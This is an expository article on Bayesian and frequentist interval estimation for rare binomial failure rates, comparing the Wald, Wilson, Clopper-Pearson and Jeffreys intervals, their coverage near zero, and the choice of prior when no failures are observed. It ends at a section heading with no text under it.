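# Adaptive Bayesian interval estimation for rare binomial events, and its use when failure rates are very small

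## The binomial model, beta priors and the two kinds of interval

Suppose a system has run 10,000 times without failing. Its observed failure rate is zero, but its true rate may not be, because a system that fails on average once in 20,000 runs has about a 60% chance of completing 10,000 runs without a failure. A useful estimate is therefore a range of failure rates compatible with the record.

Adaptive Bayesian interval estimation for rare binomial events is a group of methods for finding a range of plausible values for the rate of a rare event. A binomial event has two possible outcomes, here failure or no failure. A Bayesian method starts from a probability distribution for the unknown rate and revises it when data arrive. An adaptive one also lets something statisticians usually fix in advance, such as the starting distribution, depend on the situation. Statisticians have long studied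 the general problem, and Hofer and Held (2022), in *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score*, count more than 55 ways to build an interval for a proportion. Rare events are a hard case that matters in practice. *Adaptive Bayesian Interval Estimation for Rare Binomial Events* (2025) cites reliability standards that set acceptable failure probabilities as low as 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶.

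### The binomial model

Call each occasion on which the system can fail a trial, and write p for the failure rate, the probability that a single trial ends in failure. In n trials the probability of exactly k failures is

P(k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. For a record without failures this reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 10,000, a system with p = 1 in 1,000 would produce a clean record about once in 22,000 attempts, so the data all but exclude that rate. At p = 1 in 10,000 the chance of a clean record is 37%, at 1 in 100,000 it is 90%, and at 1 in a million it is 99%. The record hardly distinguishes the last two.

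The formula assumes that p is the same on every trial and that trials are independent, so a failure on one makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. Trials can still differ in difficulty. If each demand on the system is drawn at random from a stable mix of easy and hard ones, p is the average failure probability over that mix. A software update halfway through the record violates the assumption of constant p. If the test mix differs from the mix in real use, p is the failure probability in testing rather than in use. When a shared fault causes clusters of failures, 10,000 trials can carry only as much information as far fewer independent ones.

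### Beta priors and the update

A Bayesian analysis needs a prior, which is a probability distribution assigned to p before seeing the data. The usual choice is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density on the range from 0 to 1 is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ and whose mean is a/(a + b). Two standard defaults are the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats all values of p as equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), which is densest near 0 and 1. The Jeffreys prior comes from a rule that gives equivalent priors whether it is applied to p or to a transformation of p, such as its logarithm.

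Beta priors are convenient because of how they combine with binomial data. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior density by the probability of the data, and the exponents add:

pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = pᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹

The posterior, the distribution of p given the data, is again a beta density, Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The k failures are added to a, and the n − k successes to b.

For the opening question, a uniform prior and 10,000 trials without failure give Beta(1, 10,001). Its mean is 1/10,002, close to 1 in 10,000. The posterior probability that p lies below some value u is 1 − (1 − u)¹⁰⁰⁰¹. Setting this to 0.95 gives u = 0.0002995, so under this prior p is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% probability. The Jeffreys prior would lower that bound to 1.9 in 10,000, so the choice of default prior matters.

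If the system then runs another 10,000 times and fails once, the old posterior becomes the new prior and the update gives Beta(2, 20,000), the same result as a single calculation from all 20,000 trials. The mean hardly changes. The 95% bound drops from 3.0 to 2.4 in 10,000 despite the failure, because there are now twice as many trials.

### Credible intervals and confidence intervals

A credible interval is a range that contains a stated share of the posterior probability, called its credible level. Many ranges contain 95%, so a further rule is needed to choose one. A 95% equal-tailed interval leaves 2.5% of the posterior probability below it and 2.5% above. A highest-density interval contains the values of p where the posterior density is greatest, which makes it the shortest range with the required probability. With a uniform prior and one failure in 10,000 trials, the 95% equal-tailed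 interval runs from 0.24 to 5.57 per 10,000, and the highest-density interval from 0.04 to 4.77.

The difference between the two intervals is a bigger problem when there are no failures. In the example above, the posterior density is highest at p = 0, so the highest-density interval starts there. The equal-tailed interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% of the posterior probability, and so excludes the values of p with the highest density. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) avoid this for the Jeffreys prior by setting the lower limit to zero whenever k = 0.

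Safety questions often concern only how high p could be. A one-sided upper bound answers them by giving the value that p is below with a chosen posterior probability, such as 95%. The 95% bound equals the upper end of a 90% equal-tailed interval, not a 95% one, as Lu (2020) explains in *Estimating Instrument Performance*.

Confidence intervals start from a different idea. Here p is a fixed unknown number without a distribution, and the randomness lies in the sample. A confidence procedure is a rule that assigns to every possible failure count k a lower limit L(k) and an upper limit U(k). Its coverage at a given p is the probability of drawing a sample whose interval contains that p:

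coverage(p) = sum of P(k) over all k for which L(k) ≤ p ≤ U(k)

A 95% procedure is meant to have 95% coverage for every p, and this target is called the nominal level. Because k takes only whole-number values, no ordinary procedure has exactly 95% coverage at every p, and for rare events the coverage of some popular procedures is far from 95%.

### Four intervals for one failure in 10,000 trials

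The observed rate is p̂ = k/n, z = 1.96 is the normal quantile for a 95% interval, and B(q; a, b) is the point below which a Beta(a, b) distribution has probability q.

The Wald interval, long the textbook standard, treats p̂ as normally distributed and estimates its standard error from the data:

p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The Wilson interval also uses the normal approximation, but computes the standard error from each candidate value of p and keeps the candidates that a test would not reject. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

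(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

The Clopper-Pearson interval replaces the approximate test with exact binomial ones. Its lower limit is the p at which k or more failures would have probability 2.5%, and its upper limit is the p at which k or fewer would. In beta quantiles, these limits are

B(0.025; k, n − k + 1) and B(0.975; k + 1, n − k)

with a lower limit of 0 when k = 0. The Jeffreys interval is the equal-tailed credible interval from the Jeffreys prior:

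B(0.025; k + 1/2, n − k + 1/2) and B(0.975; k + 1/2, n − k + 1/2)

For k = 1 and n = 10,000 the limits, in failures per 10,000 trials, are as follows.

| Interval | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.96 | 2.96 |
| Wilson | 0.18 | 5.66 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.025 | 5.57 |
| Jeffreys | 0.11 | 4.67 |

The Wald interval includes impossible negative values, and its upper limit is little more than half the Wilson limit. With no failures, it shrinks to the single point p = 0 at any confidence level. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the Jeffreys interval because the two use different beta quantiles. The first parameter of the beta distribution is k + 1/2 for both Jeffreys limits, but k for the lower Clopper-Pearson limit and k + 1 for the upper. Hofer and Held interpret the Clopper-Pearson limits as coming from two different priors, Beta(0, 1) for the lower limit and Beta(1,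 0) for the upper.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% in a credible interval is a statement about p given this record and this prior, whereas the 95% in a confidence interval describes the procedure before anyone has seen the record. People often confuse the two. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that even experienced, well-educated readers take a 95% confidence interval to contain the true value with probability 95%. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) argues against that reading.

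Clopper-Pearson intervals can meet their 95% coverage guarantee even when every interval computed from a particular failure count is wrong. In an invented example, a maker ships many systems, of which 99% have a failure rate of 1 in a million and 1% have a rate of 1 in 1,000. Each system runs 10,000 times, and an inspector computes an interval for each. At both rates, at least 95% of the intervals contain the true p. But every system that failed exactly once gets an interval from 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000, which contains neither rate. Few systems fail exactly once, because the good ones rarely fail at all and the bad ones usually fail about ten times, so these errors don't bring coverage below 95%.

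A posterior probability is reliable only if the prior is. An analyst who knew the mix and used it as the prior would conclude, after one failure, that the system is a good one with probability above 99.9%. An analyst who used the Jeffreys prior would report an interval of 0.11 to 4.67 per 10,000 and would also be wrong.

Credible intervals have a weak coverage guarantee of their own. If p is drawn at random from the prior and the data are then generated from that p, a 95% credible interval contains p in exactly 95% of cases. This is an average over the whole prior. The uniform prior places only 0.1% of its probability on failure rates below 1 in 1,000, and the Jeffreys prior about 2%. Coverage could therefore be very poor throughout the range that matters for a reliable system, with little effect on the average.

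### The Poisson and gamma approximation

For rare failures the arithmetic simplifies a great deal. When n is large and p small, the binomial probabilities depend almost entirely on the product λ = np, the expected count, which is the average number of failures in a sample of n trials. They are then close to the Poisson probabilities

P(k) ≈ λᵏ exp(−λ)/k!

The posterior simplifies in the same way. Putting p = λ/n into the beta posterior gives a density for λ proportional to

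λᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ (1 − λ/n)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹

As n grows, with b and k small relative to n, the second factor approaches exp(−λ). The product λᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ exp(−λ) has the form of a gamma density with shape a + k and scale 1, written Gamma(a + k, 1). So the posterior of np is close to a distribution that does not depend on n or b, and each endpoint of an interval for p is approximately a fixed number divided by n.

A chi-square table gives the gamma quantiles, because a quantile of Gamma(m, 1) is half the chi-square quantile with 2m degrees of freedom. For the Jeffreys prior and one failure, m is 3/2. *Upper tail probabilities of chi-squared distributions* lists 0.2158 and 9.3484 for three degrees of freedom, and halving them gives the Jeffreys limits found above, 0.108 and 4.67. The same method gives the following 95% limits, each to be divided by n. The Jeffreys column uses the convention that the lower limit is zero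 at k = 0.

| Failures k | Jeffreys interval | Uniform-prior interval | Clopper-Pearson interval | One-sided upper bound, Jeffreys | One-sided upper bound, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2.51 | 0.025 to 3.69 | 0 to 3.69 | 1.92 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.108 to 4.67 | 0.242 to 5.57 | 0.025 to 5.57 | 3.91 | 4.74 |
| 2 | 0.416 to 6.42 | 0.619 to 7.22 | 0.242 to 7.22 | 5.54 | 6.30 |
| 3 | 0.845 to 8.01 | 1.090 to 8.77 | 0.619 to 8.77 | 7.03 | 7.75 |

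The error of the Poisson approximation is negligible at the sample sizes of interest. For one failure in 10,000 trials, the exact Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 5.570 per 10,000 and the approximate limit is 5.572. The error is noticeable in small samples with common events. For n = 20 and p = 0.1, Lu gives the probability of no failures as 0.12 under the binomial model and 0.14 under the Poisson.

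The scaling means that one failure in ten thousand trials and one failure in ten million give the same relative uncertainty. Under the Jeffreys prior, the upper limit is 43 times the lower in both cases, and only a larger failure count reduces that ratio.

Gamma(a + k, 1) also shows where the prior acts. The parameter a adds to the failure count, so changing it by half a failure has a large effect when k is 0 or 1. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) warns that the prior can have a strong influence once p is around 1/n or smaller. The parameter b adds to the success count and matters only when it is comparable with n.

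### Three meanings of "adaptive"

The intervals above use a fixed procedure, with a default prior or none and a level of 95%. Methods called "adaptive" change this procedure in quite different ways.

*Adaptive Bayesian Interval Estimation for Rare Binomial Events* keeps the Jeffreys prior and adapts the credible level. It uses simulation to search levels from 98% to 99.9% for one that gives narrow intervals while keeping coverage at 95% or more. Raising the level widens the interval without changing the gamma distribution from which the limits are taken. With no failures, going from 95% to 99% increases the upper limit of the plain Jeffreys interval from 2.51/n to 3.94/n.

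Another approach keeps the level at 95% and adapts the prior to a coverage target. *Calibrated Bayesian Credible Intervals for Binomial Proportions* uses one beta prior for the lower limit and its mirror image for the upper, with a single parameter that moves the interval between Jeffreys and Clopper-Pearson. Requiring only correct average coverage over all values of p moves the interval towards Jeffreys, while limiting the errors on each side within ever narrower ranges of p moves it towards Clopper-Pearson. With no failures, the upper limit rises from 2.51/n under Jeffreys to 3.69/n under Clopper-Pearson.

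Finally, the prior can adapt to other data, such as the record of an earlier version or of similar systems. Lu recommends using historical information where it exists and regards default priors as a last resort. Hierarchical models, which estimate many related proportions together, are a more formal way to do this; *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025) studies the coverage of the intervals they produce. Unlike the other two adjustments, using other data adds information about p, so it can make an interval much narrower. If 90,000 earlier trials without failure count in full, a uniform prior becomes Beta(1, 90,001). After 10,000 more trials without failure, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 3 in 100,000, instead of the 3 in 10,000 from the new trials alone. This tenfold reduction is justified only if the earlier system had the same failure rate as the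 present one.

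## Coverage when the expected number of failures is near zero

Whether an interval needs adapting depends on how far its coverage falls below the nominal level. For a binomial failure rate, coverage can be computed exactly, without simulation. Given n, p and the rule for the interval, coverage is the sum of the binomial probabilities of all failure counts whose intervals contain p.

### Why coverage jumps

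Coverage at p is the total probability of the counts k whose intervals contain p. The binomial probabilities change smoothly with p, but coverage jumps up by the probability of k failures when p rises past the lower limit L(k), and drops by that probability when p rises past the upper limit U(k). A plot of coverage against p is therefore an uneven sawtooth. The jumps are small when p is moderate and n is large, because each count has a small probability. When the expected count λ = np is near zero, k is almost always 0 or 1, so adding or removing a single count can change coverage by 10 or 15 percentage points.

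More data can make coverage worse. Brown and colleagues calculated the coverage of the 95% Wald interval for p = 0.005 and found that it rises to 94.5% at n = 591, then falls to 79.2% at n = 592. The upper limit after one failure is about 2.96/n, which drops below 0.005 at n = 592, so the interval after exactly one failure no longer contains p. Coverage recovers to 94.8% by n = 953, then falls to 85.2% at n = 954, when the interval after two failures also no longer contains p.

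### The lowest points near zero

With no failures, the Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys intervals all start at zero (for Jeffreys by convention). With one failure, they start at a positive value c/n. If p is just below c/n and the expected number of failures λ is small, the interval contains p only when there are no failures, so coverage is the probability of no failures, about exp(−c). If p is just above c/n, the interval for one failure also contains p, and coverage rises to about (1 + c)exp(−c).

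For Clopper-Pearson, Jeffreys and the uniform prior, c is the lower limit at k = 1 in the earlier table of Poisson limits. For Wilson, c is 0.1765, the smaller root of (1 − λ)² = 3.84λ, which gives the limits for one failure in the Poisson approximation. At k = 0, the lower endpoint of the uniform-prior interval below is zero, as it is for the Jeffreys interval.

| 95% interval | Lower limit at k = 1, times n | Coverage just below it | Coverage just above it |
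|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.0253 | 97.5% | 99.97% |
| Jeffreys | 0.108 | 89.8% | 99.5% |
| Wilson | 0.1765 | 83.8% | 98.6% |
| Uniform prior | 0.242 | 78.5% | 97.5% |

Brown and colleagues report the same limiting coverage for the Wilson interval, 0.838 at p = 0.1765/n. The Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage also jumps here, but by construction it stays above the nominal level.

A larger sample moves these dips to smaller p but doesn't make them shallower. A dip at λ = c occurs at p = c/n. With 10,000 trials, the Wilson interval's coverage is lowest for a failure rate near 1 in 57,000, and with a million trials, near 1 in 5.7 million. For a system with a fixed p, more trials eventually raise λ past the dips. If p is 1 in 100,000, Wilson coverage is 84.4% with 17,000 trials, 98.6% with 18,000, and 89.5% just before 55,000, where the interval for two failures starts to include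 p. But an analyst who doesn't know p can't tell which side of a jump in coverage the sample is on.

The next table gives coverage, calculated with Poisson probabilities, for a wider range of expected counts. It applies to any sample of at least several thousand trials.

| Expected count np | Wald | Wilson | Jeffreys | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
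| 0.1 | 9.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.17 | 15.6% | 84.4% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 91.0% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 92.0% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| 2 | 86.4% | 94.7% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 2.6 | 92.4% | 95.1% | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 87.0% | 96.1% | 92.8% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 94.4% | 97.5% |

The Wald interval shrinks to the single point zero when no failures occur, so it can contain p only if there is at least one failure, and at small λ its coverage is roughly λ. Published calculations agree with the table. For p = 1 in a million and five expected failures, *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) tabulates coverage of 87.0% for the normal-approximation (Wald) interval and 98.0% for the exact one. The paper's text gives 85.8% for the Wald interval, but the exact sum supports the tabulated figure. The paper also tries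 an interval built from the Chernoff bound, a general inequality for tail probabilities, which covers p 99.9% of the time because it is much wider than necessary.

Two intervals can have similar coverage but err in opposite directions. At λ = 0.17, the Wilson interval misses the true rate whenever a failure occurs, always by lying entirely above it, so the system looks worse than it is. At λ = 2.6, most of the Jeffreys interval's misses lie below the true rate. The system has a 7.4% chance of recording no failures, and the Jeffreys upper limit is then 2.51/n, which is below the true rate of 2.6/n. Misses below the true rate are the dangerous ones for a safety decision, but two-sided coverage doesn't distinguish them from misses above it.

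### Why the Jeffreys interval needs a zero endpoint

Without the zero endpoint, the equal-tailed Jeffreys interval for zero observed failures would start at about 0.0005/n. The intervals for all other counts start higher, so no interval would contain a true rate p below that value, and coverage there would be zero.

With 10,000 trials, the Jeffreys interval has this defect only at failure rates below 5 in 100 million. The uniform prior has the same defect over a wider range of failure rates. Its strict equal-tailed interval starts at 0.0253/n when no failures are observed, or 2.5 in a million for 10,000 trials. A reliable system that fails once in a million trials would pass 99% of such tests without a failure, but the interval would have zero coverage at that failure rate.

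Moving the lower endpoint to zero increases the posterior probability in the interval at k = 0 from 95% to 97.5%. An analyst could restore 95% by lowering the upper limit, from 2.51/n to 1.92/n for the Jeffreys prior. Coverage would then drop to about 84% for rates just above 1.92/n, because zero failures are still fairly likely at those rates and the resulting interval would no longer contain p.

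### What Brown, Cai and DasGupta recommended

Brown and colleagues compared the Wald interval with several alternatives by calculating coverage and expected length directly, mostly for n up to 100. They mainly criticized the Wald interval, which they thought should not be used at all. They collected 11 popular textbooks' conditions for using it, such as an expected count (np) of at least 5 or 10, and showed that these don't guarantee good coverage. When np is at least 5, the lowest coverage in large samples is still no higher than 87.5%, and when np is at least 10, it is no higher than 92.6%.

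Brown, Cai and DasGupta recommended the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for n up to 40 and the Agresti-Coull interval for larger n. The Agresti-Coull interval applies the Wald formula after adding about two failures and two successes to the data. They considered all three comparable in larger samples and preferred Agresti-Coull for its simplicity. Choosing by n is little help when failures are rare. With 10,000 trials and an expected number of failures λ = 0.17, the sample is large by this rule, but the Wilson interval's coverage is still only 84%. The Agresti-Coull interval avoids the dips in coverage near zero by being wide. When no failures are observed, its upper limit is about 4.64/n, compared with 2.51/n for Jeffreys and 3.69/n for Clopper-Pearson.

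Brown and colleagues proposed changes to correct the coverage problems near the boundary. For the Wilson interval, they replaced the lower limits after one, two and three failures with 0.051/n, 0.355/n and 0.818/n. Each limit is the failure rate at which that many failures or more have probability 5%, so coverage is still 95% when the interval for that count starts to include the true rate. For the Jeffreys interval, they set the lower limit after one failure to zero, which removes the dip at 0.108/n, and raised the upper limit after no failures to the Clopper-Pearson value.

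The second Jeffreys repair addresses a dip in coverage near λ = 2.5, which Brown and colleagues attribute to an upper limit that is too small at k = 0. The depth of the dip depends on n. In samples of up to about 1,000 trials, the interval for no failures ends just before the interval for six failures begins. When p lies in the gap between them, only one to five failures give an interval containing p, and coverage is about 88%. In larger samples the two intervals overlap slightly, and the lowest coverage is 90.4%. Shallower dips remain after both repairs, including dips to 92.6% near λ = 4.67 and 92.3% near λ = 6.42. Brown and colleagues were ambivalent about the changes and conceded that their choice for the Jeffreys interval had no fundamental motivation.

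They also argued that the Jeffreys interval is close to a "mid-P" version of Clopper-Pearson, which counts only half the probability of the observed count when testing each value of p. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, points out that a key equation in this argument is wrong because it replaces the inverse of a sum of two functions with the sum of their inverses. In any case, the resemblance is weakest at the counts that are most likely when failures are rare. With zero failures, the mid-P upper limit is 3.00/n, about a fifth higher than the Jeffreys limit.

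### Minimum or average coverage

Judging these intervals requires choosing between a minimum and an average standard for 95% coverage. Under the minimum standard, coverage must be at least 95% at every p. Under the average standard, coverage can fall below 95% at some values of p if it exceeds 95% at others. The Clopper-Pearson interval meets the minimum standard, while the Jeffreys interval does very well by the average standard when all values of p count equally.

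The discussion published with the paper by Brown and colleagues was largely about whether coverage should ever be allowed to fall below the stated level. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta also thought undercoverage worse than overcoverage, and asked who would hire a fortune teller less accurate than advertised. Brown and colleagues replied that statistical models are usually approximations, so their coverage statements are approximate too, and that insisting on a minimum makes intervals longer. Thulin answers that the binomial model is unusual because one can often be sure that it is correct. This is true for items drawn at random from a large batch, but much less certain for consecutive runs of one software system, where a guarantee of exact coverage depends on an independence assumption that may fail.

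Thulin's expansion for large n shows that the Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least the nominal coverage, is wider than the Jeffreys interval by about 1/n on average, almost regardless of p and the confidence level. For any p between 0.05 and 0.95, Clopper-Pearson needs about 40 more trials than Jeffreys to bring the expected width down to 0.05.

Thulin derived the result for a fixed p and a growing sample, but the excess width of the Clopper-Pearson interval over the Jeffreys interval is similar at very small failure counts. In the Poisson limit, it is 0.98/n to 0.99/n with one, two or three failures, and 1.18/n with none. An excess of about 1/n adds little to the interval's width after 100 failures, but with no failures the excess makes the interval 47% wider. An analyst with no failures would thus need 47% more trials to report the same upper limit by Clopper-Pearson as by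 Jeffreys.

Some shorter intervals still meet the minimum standard. Corcoran and Mehta favoured the Blyth-Still-Casella interval, which a computer finds by searching over acceptance regions. At n = 25, they found it shorter on average than the Wilson interval for p below 0.1. Thulin objects that such intervals lose natural properties. For instance, the 90% Blyth-Still-Casella interval need not lie inside the 95% one. He also considers raising the confidence level of an approximate interval until its minimum coverage is adequate, but concludes that the result is generally worse than the Clopper-Pearson interval.

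A more basic problem with the average standard for rare events is that the result depends on how the average weights p. With 10,000 trials, every dip in coverage in the tables above occurs at a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, so the dips hardly affect an average that weights all values of p equally.

The share of p values with poor coverage can also miss the worst dips near zero when the sample is large. Zhou, Li and Yang (2008), in *Improving interval estimation of binomial proportions*, computed the share of p values at which a 95% interval covers less than 93% of the time. At n = 10 this was 13.4% for Wilson and 20.6% for Jeffreys. They used 10,000 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, starting near 0.0001, a grid fine enough for their samples of at most 100 trials. In a sample of 10,000 trials, the smallest of those values would give an expected count of 1, and the worst dips would occur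 at smaller values of p.

Even the minimum coverage can be misleading if it excludes the smallest rates. Thulin reports a minimum coverage at n = 250 of about 0.88 for Jeffreys and 0.93 for Wilson, taken over p from 0.01 to 0.99. That range starts at an expected count of 2.5 failures, so it includes the Jeffreys dip near that count but excludes the much deeper Wilson dip at p = 0.0007. Extending the range down to zero would reverse the ranking of the two intervals.

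A compromise is to average coverage over the failure rates that are plausible for the system. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012), also by Thulin, adjusts the level of the Clopper-Pearson interval until its coverage, averaged over a prior or posterior distribution for p, equals the nominal level. When p is believed to be near zero, the adjusted intervals had better coverage and shorter expected length than the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals. However, coverage may be poor at rates far from those the analyst expected, which is a serious problem if the system is much less reliable than its maker believed.

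### Requiring a useful margin of error

An interval can have high coverage and still be too wide to be useful. If the failure rate p is 1 in a million, an interval from 0 to 4 in 10,000 contains p but is 400 times as wide as p. McGrath and Burke (2023), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, therefore judge an interval by both its coverage and its relative margin of error, which is the half-width divided by p. They recommend planning for a relative margin between 10% and 50%.

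For the Wald interval the number of trials needed for a relative margin r is

n = z²(1 − p)/(r²p)

where p is a guess made in advance. For small p this means that np must be about 3.84/r². A 50% margin takes about 15 expected failures, a 40% margin 24, and a 10% margin 384, however rare the failures are. At p = 0.001 and r = 40%, McGrath and Burke obtain about 24,000 trials by Wald, 25,000 by Wilson and 34,000 by Clopper-Pearson. At p = 1 in a million each figure is a thousand times larger.

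The gap of 10,000 trials between Wald and Clopper-Pearson looks much larger than Thulin's estimate of the extra trials an exact interval needs. Most of the gap comes from how the margin is defined. McGrath and Burke require both Clopper-Pearson limits to lie within 40% of p, and the upper limit is farther from p. If half the total width had to be 40% of p instead, about 26,500 trials would be enough. Thulin warns against using half-widths as error tolerances because most of an interval for a small p lies above p.

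McGrath and Burke compare the Wald, Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Agresti-Coull intervals, but not Jeffreys. They require coverage between 94% and 96% and an expected relative margin of error of at most 50%. All four intervals first meet both conditions at about 16 to 18 expected failures, for every p from 0.1 down to one in a million. They argue that the Wald interval's poor coverage in smaller samples should not count against it, because none of the four gives a usefully narrow interval there.

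The intervals agree less closely than this suggests, because their coverage keeps oscillating as n grows. At p = 0.001, all four first have coverage within the limits at 17,000 trials. To stay within the limits at every larger sample size examined, Wilson needs 26,000 trials, Agresti-Coull 37,000, Wald 74,000 and Clopper-Pearson 100,000. Clopper-Pearson needs the most because the limits exclude coverage above 96%, which would be acceptable to someone who wants at least 95%.

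Two examples show how a small difference in the number of failures affects the intervals. In a COVID-19 vaccine trial, 8 of 21,720 vaccinated participants fell ill. The Wald interval is 1.1 to 6.2 per 10,000, a relative margin of 69%. At that rate and sample size, its coverage is only 89.2%, compared with 95.2% for Wilson and 96.9% for Clopper-Pearson. Commercial jets had 23 accidents in 21.6 million departures in 2021. Here the Wald interval is 0.66 to 1.54 per million, a relative margin of 40%, and all four methods meet the coverage and margin conditions.

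For a system expected to fail once in a million trials, the McGrath and Burke standard requires about 17 million trials before the choice of interval stops mattering. This standard suits a study that aims to measure a rate, but a wide interval can be enough for a safety test that needs only an upper bound. After 10,000 trials without failure, a relative margin can't be calculated because the observed rate is zero, but the Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 3.7 in 10,000 still meets a requirement of 1 in 1,000.

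## The prior when no failure has been observed

When no failures have been observed, only the upper limit of the interval has to be estimated, and it depends on the prior more than it does at any other failure count. Statisticians disagree about which default prior is right, and some think no default is acceptable in this case.

### The rule of three

The best-known bound for a clean record needs no prior. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record has a probability of 5%:

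(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. This approximation is slightly too high. For 30 trials it gives 10%, while the exact bound is 9.5%. For 10,000 trials the difference is negligible.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, credit this "rule of three" to Louis (1981) and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). Hanley and Lippman-Hand wrote for doctors, and their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and a vaccine trial without major side effects. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, wrote that surgeons still needed reminding of the rule because many were reporting series of endoscopic operations with no deaths or even no complications. By the rule of three, 100 operations without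 a death are compatible with a death rate of up to 3%.

### Upper bounds under the default priors

With a Beta(a, a) prior and no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is approximately u/n, where u is the 95th percentile of the Gamma(a, 1) distribution. Four values of a have had serious support as defaults: 1 (uniform), 1/2 (Jeffreys), 1/3 ("neutral"), and 0 (Haldane). Kerman (2011) proposes the neutral prior in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*.

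| Prior | 95% upper bound | Posterior probability that p < 1/n | Clean trials needed for a bound of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 3.00/n | 63% | 300,000 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 1.92/n | 84% | 192,000 |
| Neutral, Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 1.47/n | 90% | 147,000 |
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | none | none | none |

The Haldane prior gives no bound when no failure has been observed, because the posterior density is then proportional to 1/p near zero. The area under that curve is infinite, so it can't be scaled into a probability distribution. Raising the parameter a slightly above 0 gives a valid posterior, but the bounds are absurdly low. Under Beta(0.01, 0.01) the bound is 0.0034/n, so 10,000 trials without a failure would be enough to claim a failure rate below 1 in 3 million. A system that fails 30 times as often would still have a 90% chance of completing those trials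 without a failure.

The uniform bound is 1.56 times the Jeffreys bound and about twice the neutral one, and these ratios stay the same as more trials pass without a failure. More data usually makes the choice of prior unimportant because the plausible values of p shrink to a narrow range around some positive rate, where most priors are nearly flat. When no failures occur, the plausible range instead shrinks towards zero, where these prior densities are proportional to pᵃ⁻¹ and so have the same shape at every scale. Of the prior probability below any small rate, 10% lies below a tenth of that rate under the uniform prior, 32% under the Jeffreys prior and 46% under the neutral prior. With ten times as many trials and still no failure, the relevant rates are ten times smaller, but these shares are the same.

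The difference between the bounds shrinks as failures are observed. From the Poisson limits given earlier, the uniform bound is 1.21 times the Jeffreys bound after one failure and 1.10 times after three.

### Coverage of the one-sided bounds

A one-sided bound misses the true rate only when it lies below it. The bound after a clean record is the lowest a procedure can give, since every failure raises it. If the expected count λ = np is less than u, all possible records give a bound above p, and coverage is 100%. Once λ passes u, clean records give a bound that is too low. They occur with probability exp(−λ), so coverage drops abruptly to

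1 − exp(−u)

Coverage first dips to 95.0% for the uniform prior, 85.3% for Jeffreys and 77.1% for the neutral prior. In the Poisson approximation, these are the lowest values for each prior. The next Jeffreys dip, at an expected count of 3.91, is to 90.1%.

With 10,000 trials, the Jeffreys upper bound first falls short of 95% coverage at failure rates between 1.92 and 3.0 in 10,000. A system with a rate of 2 in 10,000 has a 13.5% chance of showing no failures, and an analyst using the Jeffreys prior would then put its rate below 1.92 in 10,000 with 95% probability. Any prior that gives an upper bound below the rule of three (3/n) when no failures are observed has the same problem. If the true rate is between that bound and 3/n, the bound is too low whenever no failures are observed, which happens more than 5% of the time.

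The uniform-prior bound almost equals the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound because the two calculations are nearly the same. Under the uniform prior, the posterior probability that p exceeds u is (1 − u)ⁿ⁺¹. The Clopper-Pearson method uses the probability of a clean record at rate u, which is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting each to 5% gives

1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)) for the uniform prior, and 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for Clopper-Pearson.

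The uniform prior thus has the same effect as adding one trial without a failure. This is also true when failures have occurred, since the uniform upper bound for k failures in n trials equals the Clopper-Pearson upper bound for k failures in n + 1 trials. At failure rates just above the uniform bound for zero failures, coverage is 94.2% with 20 trials and less than 0.002 percentage points below 95% with 10,000. The match with Clopper-Pearson holds only for upper bounds. The large drop in the two-sided uniform interval's coverage comes from its lower limit after one failure.

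### The case for the uniform prior

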